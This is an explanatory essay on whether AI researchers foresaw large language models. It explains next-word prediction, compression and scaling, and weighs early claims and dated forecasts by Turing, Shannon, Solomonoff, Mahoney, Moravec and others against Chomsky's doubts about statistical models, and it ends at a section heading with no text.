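# Did AI researchers foresee large language models? Expert opinion before ChatGPT and what it shows about predicting capability jumps

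## What is a general-purpose pattern learner, and what would count as foreseeing one?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its makers train a neural network on a very large body of writing. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained only to assign a high probability to the next word, given the words so far. These programs now translate, answer questions, summarise documents and write software. OpenAI, the American company that develops the GPT models, released ChatGPT, the best known of these programs, on 30 November 2022.

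A general-purpose pattern learner is a system that acquires many different abilities from one training procedure applied to broad data, without anyone building it for each task. Large language models are the main example, since nobody wrote a translation module or a question-answering module for them. Such a system can be bad at many of the things it does, and it need not match people at any of them. Whether researchers foresaw large language models depends a good deal on what exactly they are supposed to have foreseen, and working that out requires some understanding of how the models work.

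### Next-word prediction and loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Take the sentence "She poured the tea into the …" and suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
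|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| pot | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| mug | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sink | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| all other words together | 0.10 | depends on the word |

The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single word, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the sentence ends in "cup", the loss is −ln(0.60), or about 0.51, and it would be zero if the model had given "cup" a probability of 1. If the sentence ends in "sink", the loss is about 3. During training, a program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct word gets more probability next time, and it repeats this over a huge number of words. If the probability of "cup" rose to 0.80, for example, the loss would fall to 0.22. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same. To write text, the program picks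 a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and predicts again.

Researchers call this first, general stage of training pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin use unfinished sentences to show what a model can learn from it. A model can lower its loss on "The square root of 4 is" by learning some arithmetic, and on "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" by learning that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Another of their examples is "The professor said that", where the next word is "he". The loss falls whenever the model gets better at predicting what people wrote, even if what they wrote is false or unfair.

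### One predictor, many tasks

A next-word predictor performs a task when someone writes the task as a text whose natural continuation is the answer. For translation, a user can type a few pairs such as "I am hungry = J'ai faim" and end with "The door is open =". The most likely continuation is then the French translation. For a factual question, the user types the question followed by "A:", since the training text contains many lists of questions with their answers. For classification, Jurafsky and Martin suggest writing "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For code, the user describes what a function should do, and the continuation is the function.

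*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) tested GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, on several of these tasks without any further training. The results were an early sign of general ability, but they were very uneven and mostly poor. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs; people score about 89. On short factual questions, it got 4.1% right. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It did better from French into English, scoring 11.5 on BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with human translations, but the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5.

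OpenAI researchers reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could also write simple Python programs, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. But it solved none of the problems on their new benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems), while Codex, a GPT model with additional training on public code, solved 28.8%.

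Radford and colleagues, the team behind GPT-2, argued that a model can learn tasks by predicting text because ordinary web pages contain tasks already done. For example, a page may quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model that predicts the English is translating. The loss on the translation is part of the loss on the whole text, so a model with the lowest possible loss on everything would also have the lowest possible loss on translation. They acknowledged that nobody knew whether training would get anywhere near that minimum in practice. In their small preliminary experiments, models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled examples.

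The sentence pairs in the translation example illustrate few-shot prompting, which means giving a model a task through a few examples in its input, without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which engineers change the model's parameters by continuing to train it on a dataset for one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot prompting used 10 to 100 examples and changed no parameters. Prompting with one example is called one-shot, and prompting with only an instruction is called zero-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

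This may not count as "learning". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats it as a form of pattern completion, and Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Some evidence supports recognition. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which examples with wrong answers still improved a model's performance, which suggests that the examples mainly conveyed the format. However, *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) reports that models can also continue patterns in numbers and arbitrary symbols, so the ability extends beyond language. The question of foresight doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because one pretrained model does many jobs either way.

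### From component to whole system

For most of their history, language models were minor components of larger systems. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM built them for speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s by counting how often words followed one another. Another component of the recogniser turned sound into candidate words, and the language model helped to choose among them. *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models*, a post on Pete Warden's blog, gives the example of a recogniser that has transcribed "Move it over" and must choose between "there" and "their", where the language model favours "there". Translation programs and programs that read scanned pages could also use a language model to clean up the output of other components. An engineer working on such a model would have wanted better word prediction without having any particular reason to expect it to replace the rest of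 the system.

The change took about five years:

- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the type of neural network that all the later models in this list use. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, present it as a better method for machine translation and also try it on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure.
- 2018: OpenAI introduces GPT. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrain it on about 7,000 unpublished books, fine-tune it separately for each task, and beat the previous best results on 9 of 12.
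- October 2018: Google introduces BERT, which uses the context on both sides of a word rather than only the words before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, report records on eleven tasks, again with fine-tuning for each.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and tests it on tasks without fine-tuning.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the paper on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and relies on few-shot prompting.
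- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

ChatGPT was trained differently from the earlier GPT models. OpenAI (2022) started with a pretrained GPT-3.5 model and trained it further, first on conversations people had written and then with people's rankings of its answers. ChatGPT's success is therefore good evidence for what pretraining can supply, but weaker evidence that next-word prediction alone would have produced a usable assistant.

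An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favours some solutions over others. A translation program with a hand-written grammar has a strong inductive bias, because it can only find solutions that fit the grammar. The transformer's assumptions about language are weak. In a 2025 oral history by Quanta Magazine, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, recalled an early talk in which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, stressed how little its design owed to any insight about language.

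Scaling means increasing a model's size, data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the clearest case. According to a workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes, while the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. The zero-shot score on questions about a passage, 55 for GPT-2, rose to 81.5. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. (Researchers have fitted formulas to the relation between loss and model size, data or computing power, and call them scaling laws.)

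### Four meanings of "foreseeing"

When someone is said to have foreseen large language models, the claim may be any of these:

1. The learnability claim: a machine can in principle acquire general ability by learning, without people programming each skill.
2. The text claim: predicting text is a route to that ability.
3. The scaling claim: known methods, made larger, are enough to get far.
4. The date claim: it will happen by about a given year.

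People can hold some of these and reject others. A researcher might think that machines could learn as children do, and for that reason doubt that they would learn much from text without sight or touch. Another might accept that machines can learn a lot from text and still expect progress to stall until someone invents a better network. A third might extrapolate the growth of computing power to a date and have no view on method. If all three later call themselves vindicated, or if critics call all three wrong, "foresee" means something different in each case.

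For the learnability claim, the relevant evidence is a statement that one learning procedure could acquire a wide range of skills. A prediction that machines will one day think is not enough, since whoever made it may have expected programmers to write the rules. A demonstration that a program can learn one game is not enough either.

The text claim requires more than an interest in language models, as the history of speech recognition shows. To have made it, a researcher must have said that learning to predict text would produce other abilities. The GPT-2 paper includes about as explicit a statement of this as one could ask for. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks that people demonstrate in writing, because doing so helps to predict the writing. But they published this alongside their results, so it was partly a report of what they had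 found. Their foresight was also less specific than the statement suggests. GPT-2's ability to translate from French surprised them, because they had deliberately filtered non-English pages out of the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

Someone who held the scaling claim should have said what would grow and what would improve as a result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, did this. The company expected performance on tasks such as translation and summarisation to improve with more computing power and data, and GPT-3 confirmed this fifteen months later. But the announcement didn't say how much performance would improve, so even a small improvement would have confirmed it. Spending is also evidence, because an organisation that pays for a model a hundred times larger has risked money on the outcome, although it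 may only have thought the experiment worth running. According to the workshop report, several participants expected after GPT-3 that the trend would continue well beyond that model. Participants also found it remarkable that scaling alone had produced such abilities, so they probably hadn't confidently expected it.

The date claim needs an event that outsiders can check, a deadline and preferably a probability. OpenAI's 2019 expectation had none of these. When a forecaster supplies all three, readers can score the forecast much as the table above scores the tea sentence. The less probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the worse the score is.

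A vague prediction deserves little credit under any of the four headings, because almost nothing could have shown it wrong. "Computers will one day master language" is compatible with hand-written grammars and with neural networks, and with success in 1990 or in 2190. Selection is also a problem, because many people made predictions about computing over several decades, and some were bound to sound prescient afterwards. A prediction that sounds prescient is better evidence of foresight if the same person's other predictions also did well, and checking this requires collecting the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

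Later recollections have a different weakness, which is that people who know how events turned out tend to remember having half expected them. The same bias affects how they remember their colleagues' opinions. Memories of having been wrong are somewhat more credible, since the speaker gains little by them. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said of ChatGPT in the Quanta Magazine history, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." This is decent evidence that he didn't foresee it. But his comment about everyone else is an impression of a whole field, given about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and a single document from before November 2022 could disprove it.

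The same standard applies to sceptics. Saying that "language models do not really understand" is like the vague prophecy, unless the sceptic also named something that the models would therefore fail to do. A dated prediction that models of a given type would not pass a given test without a new method contradicts the scaling claim, and it can turn out right or wrong just as that claim can.

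## Who argued before 2012 that learning from data alone could produce general ability?

The learnability claim had well-known defenders from 1950 on, but the text claim had very few. Matt Mahoney and Marcus Hutter came closest to it before 2012. Mahoney, an American programmer, argued in 1999 that a program able to compress English perfectly could also hold a conversation in it. Hutter, a German computer scientist, offered prize money in 2006 for compressing Wikipedia. The year 2012 is a convenient cut-off because a neural network won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, by a wide margin that year, and learning from large datasets soon became the usual approach in AI.

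### Teaching a machine instead of programming it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed to build a computer able to pass for a person in written conversation by writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a program written by hand would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his pace the work would take sixty people fifty years. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so might be easy to program. Experimenters would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try an altered one.

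Turing stated the learnability claim clearly when nobody could test it. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil, which fairly describes the people who train language models today. But he planned to teach the machine through rewards, punishments and commands, not through reading. He saw that rewards and punishments alone would be far too slow, because the amount of information they give the pupil can't exceed the number of times the teacher applies them. Next-word prediction avoids this problem because every word of a text provides a correction, but Turing didn't suggest it. He also mentioned, as an alternative to starting with a blank notebook, a machine with a complete system of logic built in.

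Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed a learning machine called the perceptron. It had a layer of light sensors connected at random to "association units", which sent signals in favour of one response or another. A unit's signal grew stronger whenever the unit was active. Suppose an experimenter shows the machine many squares and forces the response "1", then shows it many circles and forces "0". A new square will tend to activate units that earlier squares strengthened, so the signals for "1" will usually be stronger. In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would recognise 92% of the figures it had already seen and 85% of new ones.

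The same article announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. It also looked forward to perceptrons that translate speech and write abstracts of scientific papers, much as language models do. However, Rosenblatt thought that getting past grammar and syntax might require coupling the perceptron to a conventional computer. He was more cautious still in *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), which he wrote for fellow psychologists. He explained that the machine could learn to name the colour of a shape if it appeared on the left, but that a command such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult because it depends on a relation between two things. He concluded that speech and thinking would probably need a system "more advanced in principle". He therefore accepted the learnability claim but rejected the scaling claim for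 language in his own machine, eleven years before the critique of perceptrons that made such limits famous. Rosenblatt (1962) described the perceptron as first of all a model of the brain.

### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, measured how predictable English is. He used a person's guesses to do this because, he reasoned, anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics. He asked the person to guess an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. After a wrong guess, he gave the correct symbol and the person moved on to the next. In one passage of 129 symbols, the person guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were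 possible.

In a second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He used this method on 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, varying how many preceding letters the guesser knew. The guesser could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. The best first guess with no letters known is a space, which is right 18% of the time, but the first guess was right 80% of the time when the guesser knew 100 letters.

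From these counts Shannon estimated that each symbol carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information when the reader knows the previous 100. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If all 27 symbols were equally likely and independent, each would carry about 4.75 bits, so most of English is redundant in this sense. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. He had proved his lower bound only for an ideal guesser, but rough calculations made him fairly confident that it held for people too.

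Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that the bounds also had a more basic weakness. Except in special cases, they wouldn't converge on the true value, however long the experiment ran. A first guess counts the same whether the guesser is nearly certain or barely prefers that letter. To measure confidence, Cover and King had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A bettor who always spreads the money evenly ends with the starting amount, which corresponds to 4.75 bits per symbol, while one who always stakes everything on the right symbol multiplies the money by 27 each time, which corresponds to zero. The experiment's result, about 1.3 bits, agreed with the upper end of Shannon's range.

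Shannon's paper contains the argument behind the later claim about text, but he made none of the four claims himself. He wanted to know how redundant English is, and he didn't suggest that a machine trained to predict English would learn to do anything else.

### Why good prediction is good compression

Shannon took a passage and replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash, leaving only the wrongly guessed letters. An exact duplicate of the guesser could restore the passage from this version, because it would make the same guesses and correct the wrong ones using the letters that remained. Shannon observed that two identical prediction devices, one at each end of a telegraph line, could communicate in this way.

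Modern compression does the same with probabilities in place of guesses:

1. A predictor assigns a probability to each symbol that might come next.
2. The sender uses short codes for probable symbols and long codes for improbable ones. If four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 will do. No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends.
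3. Each code in this example has a length of exactly −log₂ p bits, where p is the symbol's probability. The average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four codes were equally long.
4. Most probabilities are less convenient than these. Arithmetic coding, the standard solution, encodes the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. Each symbol narrows the range in which the number can lie to a fraction p of its previous width. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying a number in that range takes about as many bits as the sum of all the −log₂ p.
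5. The receiver runs the same predictor, obtains the same probabilities and decodes the symbols one after another.

Comparing two predictors on the word "the" shows the benefit of better prediction. Predictor A uses only the frequency of each letter in English, as reproduced in Stony Brook University's *The Mathematics of Communication*. Predictor B also uses the preceding letters, with probabilities invented for this example.

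| Letter | Probability from A | Bits with A | Probability from B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.091 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 3 |
| H, after T | 0.061 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| E, after TH | 0.127 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whole word | | 10.5 | | 6 |

B can also do worse than A. If the word is "thy" and B gave Y a probability of 1/128, B needs 7 bits for the last letter and A needs 5.6. B saves space overall because "the" is far more common than "thy", so the saving depends on B's probabilities being close to the actual letter frequencies in people's writing.

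Conversely, a compressor that encodes a text in L bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2^−L. A language model's loss is this length in different units. Dividing the loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, so the word "cup" in the tea sentence, with a loss of 0.51, would take 0.74 bits. Training a model to lower its loss therefore also trains it to compress text, even if nobody uses it for that.

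### Induction as prediction

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, based a general theory of learning on prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he treated induction as the problem of continuing a very long sequence of symbols that contains everything the predictor knows. He thought almost every problem of learning from experience could take this form.

His solution uses every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Suppose the sequence is a hundred digits that alternate 0101 and so on, ending in 1. A program that prints "01" for ever might take 20 bits, while one that quotes all hundred digits and then prints 1s might take 120. Solomonoff gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so the short program has 2^100 times the weight of the long one, and the predicted probability that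 the next digit is 0 is close to 1. If M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

The 1964 paper offered few rigorous results, but in 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that the predictions converge on the true probabilities if any computable rule, even one involving chance, generates the sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper on what makes such a predictor universal, also describes it as reliable across all computable sequences and then across all computable probability rules. This is an extreme form of the learnability claim, since the method needs no prior knowledge of any subject.

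But no computer can run it. Some programs never produce their next digit, and Turing had shown in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify all such programs. Solomonoff maintained in the 2009 entry of his *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that this in no way prevents practical use of the method. Anyone can approximate M by considering a limited set of programs. However, an engineer would have needed to know how good the approximation would be on a given computer, and the convergence theorem doesn't show this.

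Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from predicting to acting in a 2000 paper and in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards. It weights every program that could be producing them, as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Rathmanner and Hutter later defended Solomonoff's method as a general account of inductive reasoning in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is impossible to compute. Hutter described a limited version that considers only programs of up to l bits, each running for at most t steps, but it needs about t × 2^l steps to choose each action. Even for programs of 125 bytes, 2^l has 302 digits. Hutter's theory supports the learnability claim but gives no reason to expect that a larger computer would produce general ability.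 Text has no special role in the theory, since the observations can be anything.

### Compression as a test for AI

Mahoney connected this theory to ordinary English in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). Suppose a program could calculate the probability that people would write any given text. It could then calculate the probability of any answer to a question by dividing the probability of the question and answer together by the probability of the question alone. For example, if the question takes 60 bits to encode and the question with its answer takes 63, the answer has a probability of 2^−3, or 1 in 8. A program that chose its replies with these probabilities would be indistinguishable from a person in Turing's conversation test. An ideal text compressor has exactly these probabilities, by the argument about codes. Mahoney concluded that ideal compression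 is at least as hard as passing Turing's test, and that compression on a standard body of text could objectively measure progress in AI.

This is nearly the text claim. Mahoney said in effect that a sufficiently good text predictor would answer questions, which is what GPT-2 and GPT-3 later did, badly at first. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on any particular kind of program. But his argument is about an ideal predictor, and it leaves open what a merely good one could do. Compression programs of the time could save a lot of space by exploiting spelling and common phrases, and arguably the facts and reasoning in a text account for only a small part of its bits. Mahoney also presented compression as a test, which is weaker than recommending it as a way to build AI.

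In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he had a compression program play Shannon's guessing game on Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*, with the text reduced to an alphabet of 27 symbols. The program used only the last five characters as context. The size of the compressed file showed how many bits the program needed, so he could compare Shannon's bounds with the true figure.

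Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006, when he announced the Hutter Prize with a fund of 50,000 euros. Mahoney helped to run it. Entrants had to compress the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia without losing anything, and each 1% improvement on the previous record earned about 500 euros. The size of the decompression program counted towards the total, since entrants could otherwise have hidden the text inside it. The program also had to run within about ten hours on an ordinary desktop with one gigabyte of memory.

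These rules kept the contest fair and inexpensive to enter, but they also excluded the approach that later worked. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up about 3 billion bytes at 16 bits each, thirty times the size of the uncompressed file. The successful entries combined the predictions of many small models. By 2017 they had lowered the record for the compressed file from 18.3 million bytes to about 15.3 million, or 1.22 bits per character. That is slightly below the upper end of Shannon's range, but none of these programs could hold a conversation. The comparison with Shannon's range is rough, because Wikipedia files are full of repetitive formatting that is easy to compress. Still, the results suggest that a compression score is a poor guide to a program's other abilities unless one also knows what text it learned from and how.

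### What the early neural language models were for

Meanwhile, a few researchers were training neural networks to predict text. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, trained a network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, which a program had generated from a vocabulary of 29 words. At each step the network received the new word and a copy of its own previous internal state, which served as its memory. When Elman grouped the network's internal states by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, and living things from objects, although nobody had labelled them. In another experiment the network predicted letters, and its errors were largest at the beginnings of words, as they had been for Shannon's guesser.

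Elman's result is small-scale evidence for the text claim, since the network learned something about grammar even though that was not its assigned task. But he was studying how networks can represent time and how a learner might discover the structure of language, and he didn't propose his network as a first step toward a general AI system.

Language models based on counting, like those used in speech recognition, do poorly with word sequences that are absent from their training text, as most long sequences are. To address this problem, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal trained a network that learned a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They described it in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make such a model assign a higher probability to "A dog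 was running in a room", even if that sentence is not in the training text. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing. The network's perplexity was about 24% lower than that of the best counting model on a text collection of about a million words, and about 8% lower on a larger collection of news stories. They named speech recognition, translation and information retrieval as uses, so they still thought of the language model as a component of other systems.

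*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), by Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, is the paper closest to modern practice. They trained a network to predict the next character of text from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and machine-learning papers, using eight graphics processors for about five days. Its samples had mostly correct spelling and stretches of plausible grammar, but didn't make sense for long. They mainly wanted to demonstrate a new training method, and mentioned file compression and helping people with disabilities to type as applications. More speculatively, they raised Hutter's idea that compressing text to its limit would require understanding equivalent to intelligence.

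They also wrote that a much larger network, with billions of connections, might perform better by brute force alone. This combines the text claim and the scaling claim eight years before GPT-2, and Sutskever later became one of the main advocates of larger models. But both statements are very tentative. They offered one as a speculation with a citation and the other as a possibility, and they made no prediction of what a larger network could do. The results gave readers little reason to pursue the idea, since PAQ, a compressor that Mahoney originally wrote, still predicted the same kinds of text better than the network.

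### Selected hits, missed dates and the missing step

These people may look prescient because they were selected for their successful predictions, especially since they also made predictions that failed. Forecasts with dates are the easiest way to test this objection. The table includes forecasts by two people outside this history, the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon and the British mathematician I. J. Good. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded Simon's forecast and Good's first. The research group AI Impacts includes Good's second forecast, and the earliest by Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

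| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, the average questioner identifies the machine at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Missed; language models passed versions of the test in the 2020s |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | A useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) | Missed |
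| Good, 1970 | Human-level AI in 1993, give or take a decade | Missed |
| Moravec, 1978 | Cheap hardware equal to a human brain within 10 years | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine that reads almost any English text, most likely between 1992 and 2020 | Arguably met, at or just after the end of the range |
| Moravec, 1998 | The same hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s | Roughly met, by his own estimate of the brain |

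How good a forecaster Moravec seems depends on which of his predictions we count. Taken alone, his 1998 paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, makes him look excellent. It compared the retina with programs that do similar work on images, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion operations per second. Graphics cards sold in 2022 for under 2,000 dollars come close to that rate, although the two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable. But he had made the same sort of argument in 1978 and expected the hardware by 1988. His book *Mind Children* (1988) moved the date to about 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer.

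Moravec made a version of the scaling claim, arguing that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, but he applied it to robots. He expected them to reach the abilities of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, and finally a human around 2040. He did not expect fluent conversation before a robot had the practical competence of a mouse.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has a better claim to foresight because he described the ability quite specifically. He imagined a computer that could read almost any English text and store most of it in a usable form. He expected its problem-solving to improve very rapidly once it could read the world's electronic databases. He also considered learning essential, because the meanings of words change too much with context for anyone to program them by hand. But he expected a general theory of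 problem solving to come first. He called this theory the critical bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. Engineers built English-reading programs without such a theory. Solomonoff also expected his machine to start with very simple sentences and work up to harder ones. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, a memorial article, traces his interest in such training sequences to his earliest work in the 1950s. GPT-3 instead learned from a huge mixture of web pages and books in no such order.

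Turing underestimated the hardware needed. He thought that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, that computers probably didn't need to become faster, and that the main problem was programming. GPT-3's parameters alone take up about 2,800 billion binary digits at 16 bits each.

The selection objection therefore succeeds against the dates, but it is weaker against the mathematical arguments of Solomonoff and Mahoney, which can be checked directly and don't become less sound when their author misjudges a date. Their arguments lacked a way to get from the ideal predictor to one that a real computer could train. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* (2010), Solomonoff was still explaining how his theory could be combined with practical search methods to create a very general problem-solving machine.

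Elman, Bengio and Sutskever's group had working systems, but these were small and achieved little beyond somewhat better predictions. Turning the claim about text into an engineering plan would have required evidence that an affordable improvement in prediction would bring useful abilities. None of them had that evidence in 2011, so a colleague who had read all of these works could reasonably have accepted Mahoney's argument and still expected nothing to come of it for decades.

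## Why did many linguists and AI researchers think learning from text would not go far?

Most of the doubters had sound arguments against the programs of their day. Models that counted words couldn't follow the grammar of a long sentence, the simplest neural networks couldn't learn some very simple rules, and no program had the everyday knowledge that readers bring to a text. The doubters' mistakes usually came from extending these arguments to programs that nobody had built yet. *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models* recalls that AI researchers long saw language models as "a hacky statistical approach", because the models only predicted strings and seemed to contain no knowledge of the world. This recollection dates from after ChatGPT, but documents from the time support it.

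### Word statistics and grammar

Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted a grammar that would generate all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. In *Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957), he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, and presumably nobody had ever said either, so he reasoned that any statistical model would reject them for the same reason, even though English speakers see at once that only the first is grammatical. He also used the unfinished sentence "I saw a fragile …". A speaker may never have heard either "whale" or "of" there, but knows that only "whale" fits. He concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some of the basic problems of syntax.

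Chomsky also argued that models of this kind can't connect words that are far apart. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, gives an example in his reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). In the sentence "She never, ever, ever … fiddles around", the verb must agree with "she" however often the speaker repeats "ever". A model that looks back at most n words can't ensure this agreement once there are more than n repetitions. Norvig accepts the criticism, but only for models that look back so few words. A transformer, by contrast, can relate any word to all the earlier words in its input, and GPT-3's input could be more than a thousand words long.

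Chomsky went further in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1968, reprinted in a 1969 collection), where he called the notion of the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless one". He was criticising the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described knowledge of a language as a network of sentences that a speaker associates with one another and with particular circumstances. Chomsky objected that the probability of his uttering a given English sentence was practically indistinguishable from that of his uttering a given Japanese one, so such probabilities couldn't show which language he knew. He was writing about people and made no forecast about machines. But Norvig considers the remark very influential for decades, and an engineer who took it literally would have had no reason to build a language model.

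Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM needed exactly the number that Chomsky thought useless. Their program considered many sentences that might match a recording, and for each one it multiplied two probabilities:

P(sound | sentence) × P(sentence)

The program chose the sentence with the highest product, so P(sentence) could decide between sentences that sounded alike. To estimate P(sentence), the group multiplied the probabilities of each word given the two words before it. It couldn't just count how often people had said the whole sentence, because most sentences are new. The group also reserved some probability for word sequences missing from the training text.

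Engineers call this last step smoothing. In its simplest version, they add one to every count. If "green" occurs 1,000 times in a text with a vocabulary of 9,000 words, and "ideas" never follows it, smoothing raises the estimated probability of "ideas" after "green" from zero to 1 in 10,000. A sentence that nobody has said can therefore have a probability above zero, and two such sentences can have different probabilities.

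In 2001 the computational linguist Fernando Pereira tried this on Chomsky's pair. His model also sorted words into categories learned from newspaper text, so it could capture the fact that words like "green" tend to precede words like "ideas" even if those two never appeared together in the text. It made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books published from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's example was in print, and got a ratio of about 10,000. These results refute the prediction that statistics must treat the two sentences alike. They don't show that grammar is a matter of probability, since a long grammatical sentence can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Chomsky also qualified his conclusion in a footnote, where he declined to call a better statistical account of syntax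 unthinkable and said only that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

By 2011 the dispute was largely about what a model is for. At a symposium at MIT, Chomsky complained that researchers now counted a model as successful if it approximated "unanalyzed data", a notion of success he thought was new in the history of science. Norvig replied that accurate description has always been part of science, and that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work for language before he switched to probabilities, and he saw nobody switching the other way. Not all linguists sided with Chomsky. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* largely shared Norvig's reaction.

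Another of Chomsky's objections was that a child can't learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood that lasts only 100 million seconds. Norvig answered that nobody proposes learning them one at a time, and that training adjusts many of them together. GPT-3 learned its parameters this way, but it needed far more words than any child hears, so the objection may still hold against GPT-3 as a theory of how children learn language.

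### What neural networks seemed unable to learn

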